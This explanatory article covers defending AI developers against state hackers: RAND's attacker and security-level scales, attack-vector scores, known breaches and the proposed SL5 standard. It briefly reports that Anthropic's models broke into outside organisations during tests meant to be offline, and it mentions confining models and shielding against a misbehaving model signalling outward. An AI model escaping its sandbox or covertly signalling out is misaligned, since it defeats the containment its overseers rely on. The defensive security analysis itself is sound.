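# Defending AI Systems Against Nation-State Attackers

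## State attackers, AI systems and the scales used to compare them

Defending AI systems against nation-state attackers is a branch of computer security. It covers the companies that build the most capable AI models, the data centres that run those models and the people who work on them. The attackers are governments or groups working for them. A government can put more people, money and time into an attack than any criminal group can. It also has advantages that criminals lack, such as legal cover and access to telephone and internet networks. Security specialists call the groups that carry out these attacks advanced persistent threats. These groups pick a target, stay hidden in its network for as long as they can, and usually try again if the defender removes them.

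Commercial companies have seldom planned for state attackers, and for a long time developers and governments had no shared way to describe how strong an attacker or a defence was. They now often use two scales from the US research organisation RAND (2024), one for attackers and one for defenders.

### What a state might want

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer's restrictions. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the study that introduced the two scales, explained that a thief would want this file above all because it condenses the computing, data and know-how that make a model expensive to build. The study cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the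 weights also needs only computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. The study put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so exfiltrating them (moving the stolen data out of where it is stored) is easier to notice or block than stealing a short document. Few people also need to read the whole file. For these two reasons, Nevo and colleagues thought weights were easier to protect than architecture, which an engineer can memorize and take out of the building.

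A state might prefer to steal algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, rather than a model's weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares the value of stealing each. Stolen weights give a state a working model at once, whereas stolen insights can improve every model it trains afterwards, if it has the computing power, data and engineers to use them.

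A state can also copy some of a model's abilities without entering the developer's network. It can query the model as a customer would and train its own model on the answers, a practice known as distillation.

A state may instead want to do damage, for example by planting material in the training data so that the resulting model misbehaves (data poisoning), or by disabling the systems on which the model runs. Nevo and colleagues studied only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. The descriptions of attackers in their scales also apply quite well to sabotage, since a hundred skilled people with a state behind them are dangerous whatever their aim. But the recommended defences apply much less well, because Nevo and colleagues chose them to stop weights from being stolen.

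### How the RAND authors built their scales

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, though they give the number as 31 in their conclusion. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six worked on information security for governments, and six were prominent in the security industry. The rest were four independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. The researchers also read academic papers, official documents, commercial security reports and press accounts of past attacks.

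From this material they drew up a list of 38 attack vectors in nine categories. An attack vector is one distinct way for an attacker to get closer to a target, such as a bribed employee or an unpatched flaw. They included a vector if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to real cases that had never become public. They say that attackers have used the vast majority of the 38 in practice.

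A zero-day is a software flaw that its maker does not yet know about, so called because the maker has had zero days to fix it. Such flaws turn up even in software that many people scrutinise. In OpenSSL, which much of the internet relies on to encrypt its connections, researchers reported 21 high-severity flaws in nine years, according to RAND's appendix on attack vectors. Attackers have often found such flaws years before anyone reported them, and RAND infers that a capable attacker probably knows of several at any one time.

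### Operational capacity and security levels

The attacker scale grades operations in five steps of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. One country can appear at several steps, depending on how much it commits to each operation. Nevo and colleagues defined each step by the most an operation at that step would involve, and gave each a matching security level for the defender.

| Attacker | People | Time | Budget | Matching defence |
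|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1: can probably stop amateur attempts |
| OC2: professionals looking for an easy opening | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2: can probably stop most such attempts |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider with far fewer resources but real access | Several months | Up to $1 million | SL3: can probably stop syndicates and insiders |
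| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | SL4: can probably stop most standard operations |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the strongest cyber powers | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations |

OC4 and OC5 operations involve hackers, spies who recruit people, and teams who break into buildings. The OC4 budget of ten million dollars for a hundred people over a year comes to $100,000 each, which leaves little for equipment after salaries. Such an operation differs from a criminal one because the state already has what the authors call "vast infrastructure", as well as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. OC4 operations are also routine. The authors estimate that the leading cyber powers can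 each run more than 100 a year, whereas only a handful of targets ever face an OC5 operation.

The definitions of the security levels become less confident towards the top. A system at SL3 "can likely thwart" its matching attackers, while a system at SL5 can only plausibly be claimed to stop most of its own. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. *Securing AI Model Weights* offered its lists of measures as rough benchmarks, estimates of the minimum that a system at each level would need, and warned against treating them as a formal standard. It also judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

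Later work still uses both scales. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced the definitions, extended them to algorithmic insights and increased the number of attack vectors from 38 to 44. Because the same five attackers now faced two sets of defences, the researchers used WSL1 to WSL5 for protecting weights and ISL1 to ISL5 for protecting insights. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, a design for facilities that run trained models, takes SL5 as its target.

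### Reading the feasibility scores

For each of the 38 vectors, Nevo and colleagues estimated how likely an operation at each step was to succeed. They collected scores from experts, showed them the draft results and then held workshops for debate in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published scores are rounded judgements of where opinion centred, not calculated averages.

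A score of 1 means at most a 20 percent chance of success. Each further point raises the range by 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80 percent. The table shows one vector from each of the nine categories.

| Category | Example of a vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Ready access to many zero-days | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Compromising credentials | Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
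| Undermining access control | Deliberate backdoors in algorithms or products | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Bypassing the main security system | Extra, less secure copies of sensitive data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| AI-specific attacks | Model extraction (working out weights from a model's answers) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Difficult access to data or networks | Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
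| Physical access | Evading physical access controls | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Supply chain | Outside code that the organisation builds into its own | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence | Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The scores are for attacks on a hypothetical average technology company with only the security that every such company can readily get, equivalent to SL1. If a vector involves defeating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the company is assumed to have that defence too. An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if the thief doesn't get them. A real theft would usually combine several vectors. The scores also account for the attacker's willingness to try. An armed break-in scores 2 at OC4 and 4 at OC5, and part of that gap presumably reflects how badly a state would have to want the weights before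 it sent gunmen. Most of the analysis assumes a foreign state working in secret, so a company whose own government might turn on it has a harder task than the scores imply.

The scores also describe a single operation, and a state can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.2, the top of the lowest band, the chance over ten attempts is about 89 percent. Real attempts on one company are not independent, because whatever defeated the first will often defeat the next, so the true figure would be lower. Still, an attack that scores 1 is far from impossible, and the authors used that score for attacks that a defender at that level need not plan for.

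By that test, eight vectors are likely infeasible for everyone up to OC3 and become feasible at OC4. They are:

- deliberate backdoors in the products that control access
- model extraction
- side-channel attacks, which read secrets from a machine's stray signals, such as its radio emissions
- evading physical access controls
- breaking the physical protection of hardware
- armed break-in
- placing an agent in the organisation as a job candidate
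- putting pressure on the organisation through some hold over it

A ninth, military takeover, rises above 1 only at OC5. The study's own summary speaks loosely of "about a dozen".

A company that has prepared only for criminals may never have considered any of these nine vectors. But more of the danger from a state comes from how reliably it can use the other 29, which are already open to crime syndicates or insiders. Only two of the 38 vectors have the top score of 5 at OC3, compared with nine at OC4 and 20 at OC5.

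Those last two columns are also the least reliable part of the table. The experts largely agreed about attackers up to OC3 but disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5. They agreed fairly well about ordinary digital attacks, and much less about spies, physical intrusion and supply chains. They were especially divided over side-channel attacks and ready access to many zero-days. Most agreed that nobody knew the answers for attacks specific to AI. They disagreed just as widely about defence against the most capable attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. An average of opinions this far apart should not carry much weight in a decision.

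The scores also date from the first half of 2024. *Securing AI Model Weights* says that feasibility might change substantially over time, and it marks seven of the vectors, including social engineering and all five AI-specific ones, as liable to change very quickly. The definitions of OC1 to OC5 remain useful as a common language, but the scores don't measure the threat in late 2026.

### Brittle defences

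Hiding a spare key under the doormat may work for years, but once someone finds the key, the lock no longer stops that person or anyone they tell. By contrast, a burglar with better tools gets through a thicker door sooner but still has to spend time and make noise.

The key hidden under the mat is a brittle defence, meaning one that fails completely, rather than gradually, once an attacker finds a single flaw or adapts to it. A brittle defence can stop every attacker it meets until someone finds that flaw, so a clean record is little evidence that it would stop an attacker with time to search. States have that time, and state attackers at OC5 have years.

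Nevo and colleagues concluded that in most cases exposure to just one of the 38 attack vectors can be enough to compromise an organisation, even if it is well defended against the others. In their example, a company has excellent security around its weights but has forgotten a second copy on a less protected machine, so a thief can steal that copy instead. Similarly, better protection against malicious code does not make up for an employee who takes bribes. Nevo and colleagues therefore call for independent layers of security at the higher levels, so that a single failure does not compromise the whole system.

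### Why attacks cost a state less than they seem to

Defenders often judge their security by how much it would cost to defeat. In an example from Nevo and colleagues, a defender estimates that a flaw allowing an attacker to run code through the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop, and concludes that they need to worry only about attackers with $500,000 to spend on this one target.

That reasoning fails for a state, because the state has usually paid already. It builds up a stock of flaws, tools, trained staff and access to networks, and reuses them. If it used the $500,000 flaw in 20 operations, the average cost would be $25,000 per operation. But an official deciding whether to attack a twenty-first target looks at the marginal cost, the extra expense of one more operation, which consists of some staff time plus the risk of discovery. The risk matters because if the victim notices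 the attack, the software's maker may fix the flaw, and the state loses it for every other operation too.

Governments spend heavily on cyber operations whether or not they target any AI company. Nevo and colleagues cite press reports that US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, and that the Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. They also cite an allegation that North Korea spends between $400 million and $800 million a year on its cyber operations.

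This argument is weaker when the target's systems are unique. RAND's appendix on attack vectors distinguishes flaws in widely used software, which work against almost anyone, from flaws that an attacker must find in one particular target's systems. An attacker can spread the cost of finding a flaw over many victims only with the first kind. A state attacking a unique system has to do new research, which moves its marginal cost back towards the full cost.

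### Why the public record runs low

Estimates of state capability based only on detected attacks understate both how often advanced methods succeed and how many such methods exist, and the undercount is largest for the best attackers. According to Nevo and colleagues, most advanced persistent threats go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts they interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The researchers also found many cases in which states had used a new method of attack for years, sometimes decades, before outsiders worked it out.

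Outsiders cannot check such testimony. Officials who know of secret operations cannot describe them, and people whose work is to guard against a threat may rate it higher than others would. Nevo and colleagues handled this partly by overruling experts when public evidence contradicted them, for instance when someone called an attack infeasible for a group that had already carried it out. This method can correct experts who underestimate attackers but not those who overestimate them, because public evidence cannot show that an undisclosed attack never happened.

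## What state-backed attackers are known to have done

Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of the weights of a closed AI model, meaning one whose developer keeps the weights to itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025 (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). It was written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. None of the 2026 breaches described below involved weights either.

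Attackers have taken other things from AI developers and their suppliers, and only some of those attackers have known links to a state.

| When | Target | What the attacker took | Who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to May 2023 | Google | Confidential files on AI chips and data-centre software | An employee, Linwei Ding. A judge found too little evidence that he meant to benefit the Chinese government |
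| Early 2023 | OpenAI's staff forum | Details of the design of its AI technologies | A private individual, OpenAI believed |
| Mid-2023 | Microsoft's cloud email service | A signing key, then the email of US officials | A Chinese group, according to Microsoft and the US government |
| Late 2023 to January 2024 | Microsoft's own email | Messages of senior staff | Russian intelligence, according to Microsoft and the US government |
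| March 2026 | Axios, a software library that OpenAI used | Probably nothing from OpenAI | A North Korean group, according to three security teams |
| May 2026 | TanStack, another library that OpenAI used | A few login credentials from OpenAI | No public attribution |

### The Ding case

The theft with the fullest public record was carried out by one employee, Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. US prosecutors alleged that he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files explained how to build AI data centres and did not include a trained model. They covered the AI chips Google designs for itself, a custom networking component and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. In December 2023, less than two weeks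 before he left Google, he downloaded the material to his own computer. Published counts of the files vary from more than 500 to more than 1,000, and prosecutors showed the jury more than 2,000 pages.

Meanwhile, Ding was in talks around June 2022 to become chief technology officer of a start-up in China, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that claims experience with Google's computing platform and says "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors also said he had an intern use his Google badge while he was in China, so he would appear to be at his office.

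In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). Economic espionage requires the thief to know or intend that a foreign government will benefit. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because the evidence for this was insufficient, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He let the trade-secret convictions stand. The ruling covered Ding's knowledge and intent between May 2022 and April 2023. Ding applied to a talent programme backed by the Chinese government only late in 2023, which may be why the application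 was not enough to sustain the espionage charges.

On 1 September Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for what Ding had done. In October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

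No court has found that a state was involved, so the case is much better evidence of what a single trusted person can do than of what states do. Ding copied files for almost a year and kept his job for months afterwards. On RAND's scale, a lone insider belongs at OC3, one step below the standard operations of a leading cyber power.

### Breaches at OpenAI

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report, relied on two unnamed people, who said the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its AI. Executives told the staff in April 2023, and *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that they also told the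 board. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer information and they believed he was a private individual with no known ties to a government. The police did not investigate, so only the company's word supports that belief. The public learned of the breach in July 2024.

A later attack has a much firmer link to a state. Axios is a free software library that programs use to send requests over the web, and it is downloaded about 100 million times a week. On 31 March 2026, attackers hijacked its maintainer's account and published two poisoned versions. An automated process at OpenAI downloaded and ran one of them. That process signed OpenAI's Mac applications, so it had access to the certificate that proves a program comes from OpenAI. *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes from the order in which the steps ran that the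 attackers probably did not get the certificate, but OpenAI replaced it anyway. The company reported no evidence of lost intellectual property. It blamed a misconfiguration that let the process fetch new software without pinning it to a fixed version or waiting for others to find problems.

Google's threat researchers (reported in The Hacker News, 2026), Microsoft (reported in CPO Magazine's *Axios Supply Chain Attack Hits OpenAI*) and the security company CrowdStrike (2026) all attributed the Axios attack to a North Korean group. The attackers may not have been targeting OpenAI, since the poisoned versions went to anyone who downloaded them.

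Six weeks later OpenAI reported that an attack on another shared library, TanStack, had reached two employees' devices. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the malware got into some internal code repositories and copied out a limited number of credentials, but no code. The two devices had not yet received the protections OpenAI had been rolling out since the Axios attack. This attack got further inside OpenAI than the Axios attack had, though nobody has publicly tied it to a state.

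### Microsoft and harder targets

AI developers rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, so a state that breaks into a cloud company may not need to attack the developer directly. In 2023 a Chinese group obtained a key that Microsoft used to authenticate its customers' logins, and used it to read the email of officials at the US State and Commerce departments. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. A US government inquiry could not determine how the group got the key. Congress later questioned Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, about Chinese hackers' use of the company's systems against federal networks, The Star reported.

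In the second intrusion at Microsoft, in late 2023, Russian intelligence hackers guessed the password to an old test account that lacked multi-factor authentication, then used that access to reach senior leaders' email. This is an example of the brittle defence described in the previous section, since one forgotten account undid much of the protection around the others.

States have also broken into security companies. In 2011 intruders sent employees of RSA, a company that makes login tokens, a spreadsheet containing a zero-day. They stole secret data about the tokens and used it in an attack on one of RSA's customers, the arms maker Lockheed Martin. The head of the US National Security Agency later blamed China. In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in an update to network software from the company SolarWinds, and used it to get into nine US federal agencies and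 about 100 companies. The operation went unnoticed for most of that year, until FireEye, a security company that was among the victims, found it. Attackers have also reached equipment with no internet connection, as in the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme.

These operations show that state groups can get into well-defended organisations, often through a supplier, and stay there for months. They do not prove that a state could take a model's weights out of a guarded data centre, because weights are far larger than the keys and emails stolen in these cases.

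### China-linked espionage against technology companies

CrowdStrike reported in June 2026 that China-linked groups were behind more than 58 percent of the state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology companies in the year to 31 March 2026. In its press release, CrowdStrike said these groups were stealing AI capabilities that China could not build fast enough. In its fuller summary, it called AI capabilities only "likely a high-value target", which it inferred from China's wish for technological self-sufficiency.

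The examples in that summary do not mention stolen AI work. One group targeted mail systems in East and Southeast Asia that might give access to government messages. Another tried common passwords at more than 340 mostly American organisations in several industries, and a third kept up long-term access to North American technology firms. Insurance Journal (2026) notes that CrowdStrike named none of the companies attacked, and that its technology sector includes hardware, semiconductors, IT services and software. The 58 percent could therefore include many attacks on AI developers or hardly any. It is also a share of only the attacks detected by CrowdStrike, which sells protection against them.

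North Korea's main method is to get operatives with false identities hired into remote jobs at technology companies. CrowdStrike says one such group carried out 47 percent of the state-sponsored intrusions in which a person typed commands by hand (the 58 percent is a share of a different total). CrowdStrike thinks the operatives mainly want the salaries, which go to the regime, but a spy looking for research secrets would need the same access.

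China denies hacking anyone. Its embassy in Washington dismissed CrowdStrike's findings and said China opposes hacking and fights it under the law. In November 2025 Anthropic accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using its Claude model for espionage. An embassy spokesman, Liu Pengyu, called this "unfounded speculation", according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*. No independent agency had confirmed Anthropic's attribution by then. Outsiders can check little in China's denials, or in CrowdStrike's figures while the victims remain unnamed.

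### How to read the absence of a known theft

No theft of model weights is known, which could be because the defences work, because states have not tried hard, or because they have succeeded in secret.

The absence of publicly known thefts is not, by itself, strong evidence of good defences. Suppose that states make *n* independent attempts, that each succeeds with probability *p*, and that each success becomes public with probability *d*. The chance that the public hears of no theft is (1 − *pd*)ⁿ. With ten attempts and every theft becoming public, that chance is about 11 percent if *p* is 0.2 and about 0.01 percent if *p* is 0.6, so silence would be strong evidence of good defences. If only one theft in ten becomes public, the chances are about 82 percent and 54 percent, so silence is only about 1.5 times as likely with the better defences. If nobody has tried, silence is certain however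 bad the defences are. These values are only illustrations, since nobody knows the real ones.

Two cases suggest that *d* is low, at least over a year or two. OpenAI's forum breach stayed out of the news for more than a year because the company chose not to announce it. Companies can also fail to notice a breach. In 2026 Anthropic's own models broke into outside organisations during security tests that were supposed to have no internet access. The earliest of these breaches dated from April, but Anthropic discovered them only when it audited its tests in late July (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*), even though no state was trying to hide them. Both companies' breaches did eventually become public, so a long period without reports would be stronger evidence against a breach than a short one.

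Reports about the leading developers make it hard to credit defences alone with stopping a leading cyber power. Defences good enough to stop states would be rated SL4 or above by security assessors, and testers would struggle to get through them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. That claim came from two unnamed people, and the news agency that passed it on could not verify it. Anthropic conceded that it needs to invest more against advanced state threats, as Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic* reports, while OpenAI said that it has many layers of protection. In October 2026 testers reached Anthropic's Slack, where its staff exchange messages, through flaws in other companies' products, according to thezvi's weekly newsletter, *AI #192*. A developer may guard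 its weights far better than its staff messages.

If states have not tried hard, they are presumably using easier routes. One is to download open models, since Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best models whose weights anyone can download. Another is distillation, which Anthropic has accused seven Chinese laboratories of using, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). This explanation fits CrowdStrike's examples well enough, but a state's restraint would probably end once a closed model could do something important that the state could not get another way.

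Secret success is the hardest of the three explanations to test, because a state that had stolen a model could run it inside its own agencies and never show it to anyone. The lack of public signs of theft is not evidence of secret theft, since it would be equally expected if nobody had tried. For the most capable states, the public evidence suggests that good defences are the least likely explanation, but it gives little basis for choosing between secret success and a lack of attempts.

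Better evidence is possible. A government could have its own hackers try to steal a developer's weights and publish the results of the test, which would put a rough value on *p*. Developers could search old network records for large unexplained transfers, much as Anthropic's audit found breaches that nobody had been looking for. They could also train a model to give a peculiar answer to a secret question that they never ask in public. If a foreign model gave the same answer, that would be hard to explain except by theft, although this would only catch a thief who let outsiders use the copy. Financial law may also help, because companies listed on US stock exchanges must tell investors about material cyber incidents. thezvi reports that Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Once listed, it would have less freedom to keep a serious theft secret, though the government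 can delay disclosure on national security grounds.

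## The case that state-proof protection can be built

If the Financial Times's unnamed sources are right, the leading developers would have to climb two security levels to reach SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, argues that they could do so by 2028 or 2029. About 100 people work on its technical side, including security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the buildings, chips and staff that the group thinks a developer would need. The people thanked in it include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), though it warns that not everyone named endorses the whole document. Others who are thanked run companies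 that might sell what the standard requires.

Model weights are easier to guard than most secrets of similar value. Protecting them against the strongest states (SL5) still takes special buildings, special chips and vetted staff, which a developer needs years to prepare. A developer that waits until it needs SL5 will therefore get it too late. The group wants developers to prepare the slow parts now, without yet working under SL5, so that they could switch to it within six months of deciding to.

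### Why weights are easier to guard

A model can answer questions without anyone seeing its weights, whereas people usually have to read a secret to use it. RAND relied on this from SL3 upwards. In its SL3 benchmark, even trusted staff normally reach the weights only through software that makes the weights hard to copy. A customer sends text and gets text back. A researcher who is fine-tuning the model (training it further for a particular purpose) passes data through it and sends corrections back, without ever receiving the weights.

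Researchers who need more freedom could run any code they liked alongside the weights, but take out only a little data. RAND suggested allowing perhaps 50 accounts 1 gigabyte a month each. A thief with one account would need more than 80 years to take out a one-terabyte model. But a compressed or partial copy might work nearly as well, so RAND advised developers to set limits as if the weights were a tenth of their real size or less. At a tenth of the size, a thief with one account would need about eight years, and an attacker who controlled all 50 would need two months. The allowance therefore protects much better against a lone insider than against a state that has taken over the company's accounts. At SL4, RAND added a hardware cap on the total data leaving over all connections.

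A developer can also store the weights in only a few places and give few people access to them. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, 50 people have direct access on an isolated network and 20 can make copies. Some experts RAND interviewed thought weights could never be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or unworkable. Much existing software for debugging models, or for studying how they reach their answers, reads the full weights, so developers would have to replace it or run it only on the isolated network.

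None of this helps much with algorithmic insights, which may amount to a few lines of code. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) called these insights much harder to secure than weights.

### What SL5 adds to SL4

Under RAND's SL4 benchmark, the developer keeps the weights on separate machines with a few controlled connections to the outside world. At SL5, the developer removes most of those connections and stops trusting most outside suppliers.

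| | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | Separate machines with a few controlled connections | A network with no outside connection, or sealed hardware that runs the model but cannot output its weights |
| Data allowed out | About 5 percent of the size of the weights a year over all connections | At most 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network by any means, after several people approve |
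| Stray signals | Simple precautions, such as keeping machines away from windows and thin walls | Protection equal to US rules for top-secret intelligence, plus deliberate noise and delays |
| Guarding | Guards and digital systems on every route in | Several armed guards, nobody alone with the machines, frequent inspections for bugs and drill holes |
| Software | Only reviewed programs may run | Only programs written in-house or by an extremely reliable source |
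| Hardware | Audited before use | Built in-house or recommended by highly trusted sources, with mathematical proof that key parts work correctly |
| People | Close checks on everyone with direct access to the weights | Bodyguards and counterintelligence support for senior and sensitive staff |
| Independent layers of defence | Four | Eight |

RAND counts a layer as independent only if its designers believe it would hold after every other layer had failed. If an attacker has an even chance of beating each layer, and the layers really are independent, about 6 percent of attacks get through four layers and about 0.4 percent get through eight. A system built this way should be much less brittle, but the benefit shrinks quickly if a single weakness, such as a corrupt administrator who controls several layers, can defeat them together.

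RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, even though it had left out measures that needed novel research or might prove impossible. The remaining obstacles therefore look like engineering and money, which is encouraging. The sealed hardware is a partial exception, because RAND knew of no existing example and left many questions about its design open. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, still discusses such modules in terms of what they could do, and calls protecting weights from the strongest attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security.

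RAND wanted the sealed hardware mainly so that a developer could keep serving customers. It thought standard products and methods could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Thiergart and colleagues avoid this difficulty by designing for a developer's internal work. They expect more of the most capable models' value to come from doing AI research inside the company than from answering customers, and a model used only internally doesn't need the internet. This makes the task far more manageable, but a developer that wanted to sell access to the same model would need another copy outside the isolated network, which the design would not protect and a state could target instead.

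### Why the work would have to start now

Secure buildings take a long time to build because the shielding and continuous walls have to go in during construction. Chips may take even longer. Their designers have to include security features before sending the final design to the factory, so a developer that asks for them later has to wait for another generation. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, still rely on the computer's main processor to isolate their memory and check their code, and that commercial chip makers do not claim to resist physical attack. A developer also needs time to hire and vet staff and to build a team that can keep monitoring them.

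RAND had reached a similar conclusion in 2024. It normally advises developers to finish one security level before paying for the next, because costs rise steeply. But it said a developer that has to move up several levels within a few years should begin the slowest measures of the higher levels while still completing the lower ones.

The deadline comes from forecasts about AI research. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI, which expects to have automated researchers by 2028. They argue that a stolen model could then help a rival state improve its own AI very quickly, and that states would also have a strong reason to sabotage each other's projects. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, where Thiergart is a senior director, expects that on the default path developers will automate AI research before they reach SL5.

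Developers have little time to reach SL5. If the slowest part takes two years to prepare and the switch to SL5 takes another six months, a developer that needs SL5 by the end of 2028 would have had to start by the middle of 2026. The two years are only an illustration, because Thiergart and colleagues give no lead time for each part. Thiergart said in May 2025 that the effort was probably about three years late. She estimated then that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, which is close to where the Financial Times's sources put OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. Both estimates are informal, but together they suggest slow progress.

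Even if the first date were missed, there would still be reason to prepare, since a state could steal or sabotage later models. Some supporters want the government to speed up the work. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national programme to reach that level.

### The form of the standard

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53, which many high-security organisations already use. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their standard as an overlay, meaning a set of additions to that catalogue. Each entry reprints NIST's text and then gives the SL5 version. For example, one NIST control requires two people to approve certain commands but lets each organisation choose which ones. The SL5 version applies this control to operations on protected models and their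 encryption keys, and it requires anyone handling weights to get approval from at least one person with the highest staff clearance.

The SL5 Task Force's draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026, web edition updated in June) has, by its own count, 43 controls in 10 of NIST's families. Eleven concern systems and communications, and nine concern supply chains. Ten of the controls on suppliers and outside developers consist mostly of instructions to follow another NIST guide, so the draft contains less new material than 43 suggests.

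A developer that met all 43 would still not be at SL5, because this first version covers only the measures that take longest to prepare. Later versions will build on existing US rules for classified systems.

### What each part is meant to stop

All SL5 work takes place on a network with no connection to the outside, so an attacker cannot reach it over the internet. The machines that handle the weights sit in weight enclaves within that network and run only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed. This is meant to stop an intruder from running their own program on those machines. Researchers cannot write and run code interactively in an enclave, so they do this in the outer part of the network, where AI models can also run experiments under confinement.

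The enclave's outgoing link has a physical speed limit, so even if an attacker defeats every other protection unnoticed, the weights should take too long to get out. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this works only while models are much larger than the outputs researchers need, and RAND's experts disagreed sharply over whether such limits are effective at all. Each enclave occupies a single building and has no direct network link to another enclave. Staff have to carry weights elsewhere on encrypted disks, which might make training one model across several sites impractical.

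Other traffic between buildings passes through at least two encryption devices in a row, each made by a different company. A state that taps the cable might know of a flaw in one device or have persuaded its maker to build in a backdoor, but it would still have to break the other. The NSA uses the same idea, which it calls the "Rule of Two". Enclave traffic that leaves the secure area also has to run through hardened pipes with alarms, even if it is encrypted. US rules for classified buildings require such pipes only for unencrypted traffic.

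The buildings follow parts of ICD 705, the US directive for rooms in which officials handle secret intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a closed shell that muffles sound, and builders leave out windows unless safety codes require them. People enter through two interlocking doors, which stop an intruder from slipping in behind an employee. Staff may not bring in phones or other wireless devices. Metal enclosures around the machines that process protected models weaken escaping radio signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billionfold cut in power, so a spy outside cannot read secrets from the signals. The same shielding could stop a misbehaving AI model from using those signals to communicate.

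A state that alters a chip during manufacture could bypass every other protection, so the developer also checks its supply chain. It tests a sample of chips before accepting a delivery, inspects important parts with methods such as X-rays, and buys from several suppliers where it can. The chips must encrypt what they send one another and run only signed code. They must also block the host computer from accessing their memory, so a hacker who takes over that computer cannot simply read the weights. Data from outside can also carry an attack, so the developer holds it in a separate area for screening.

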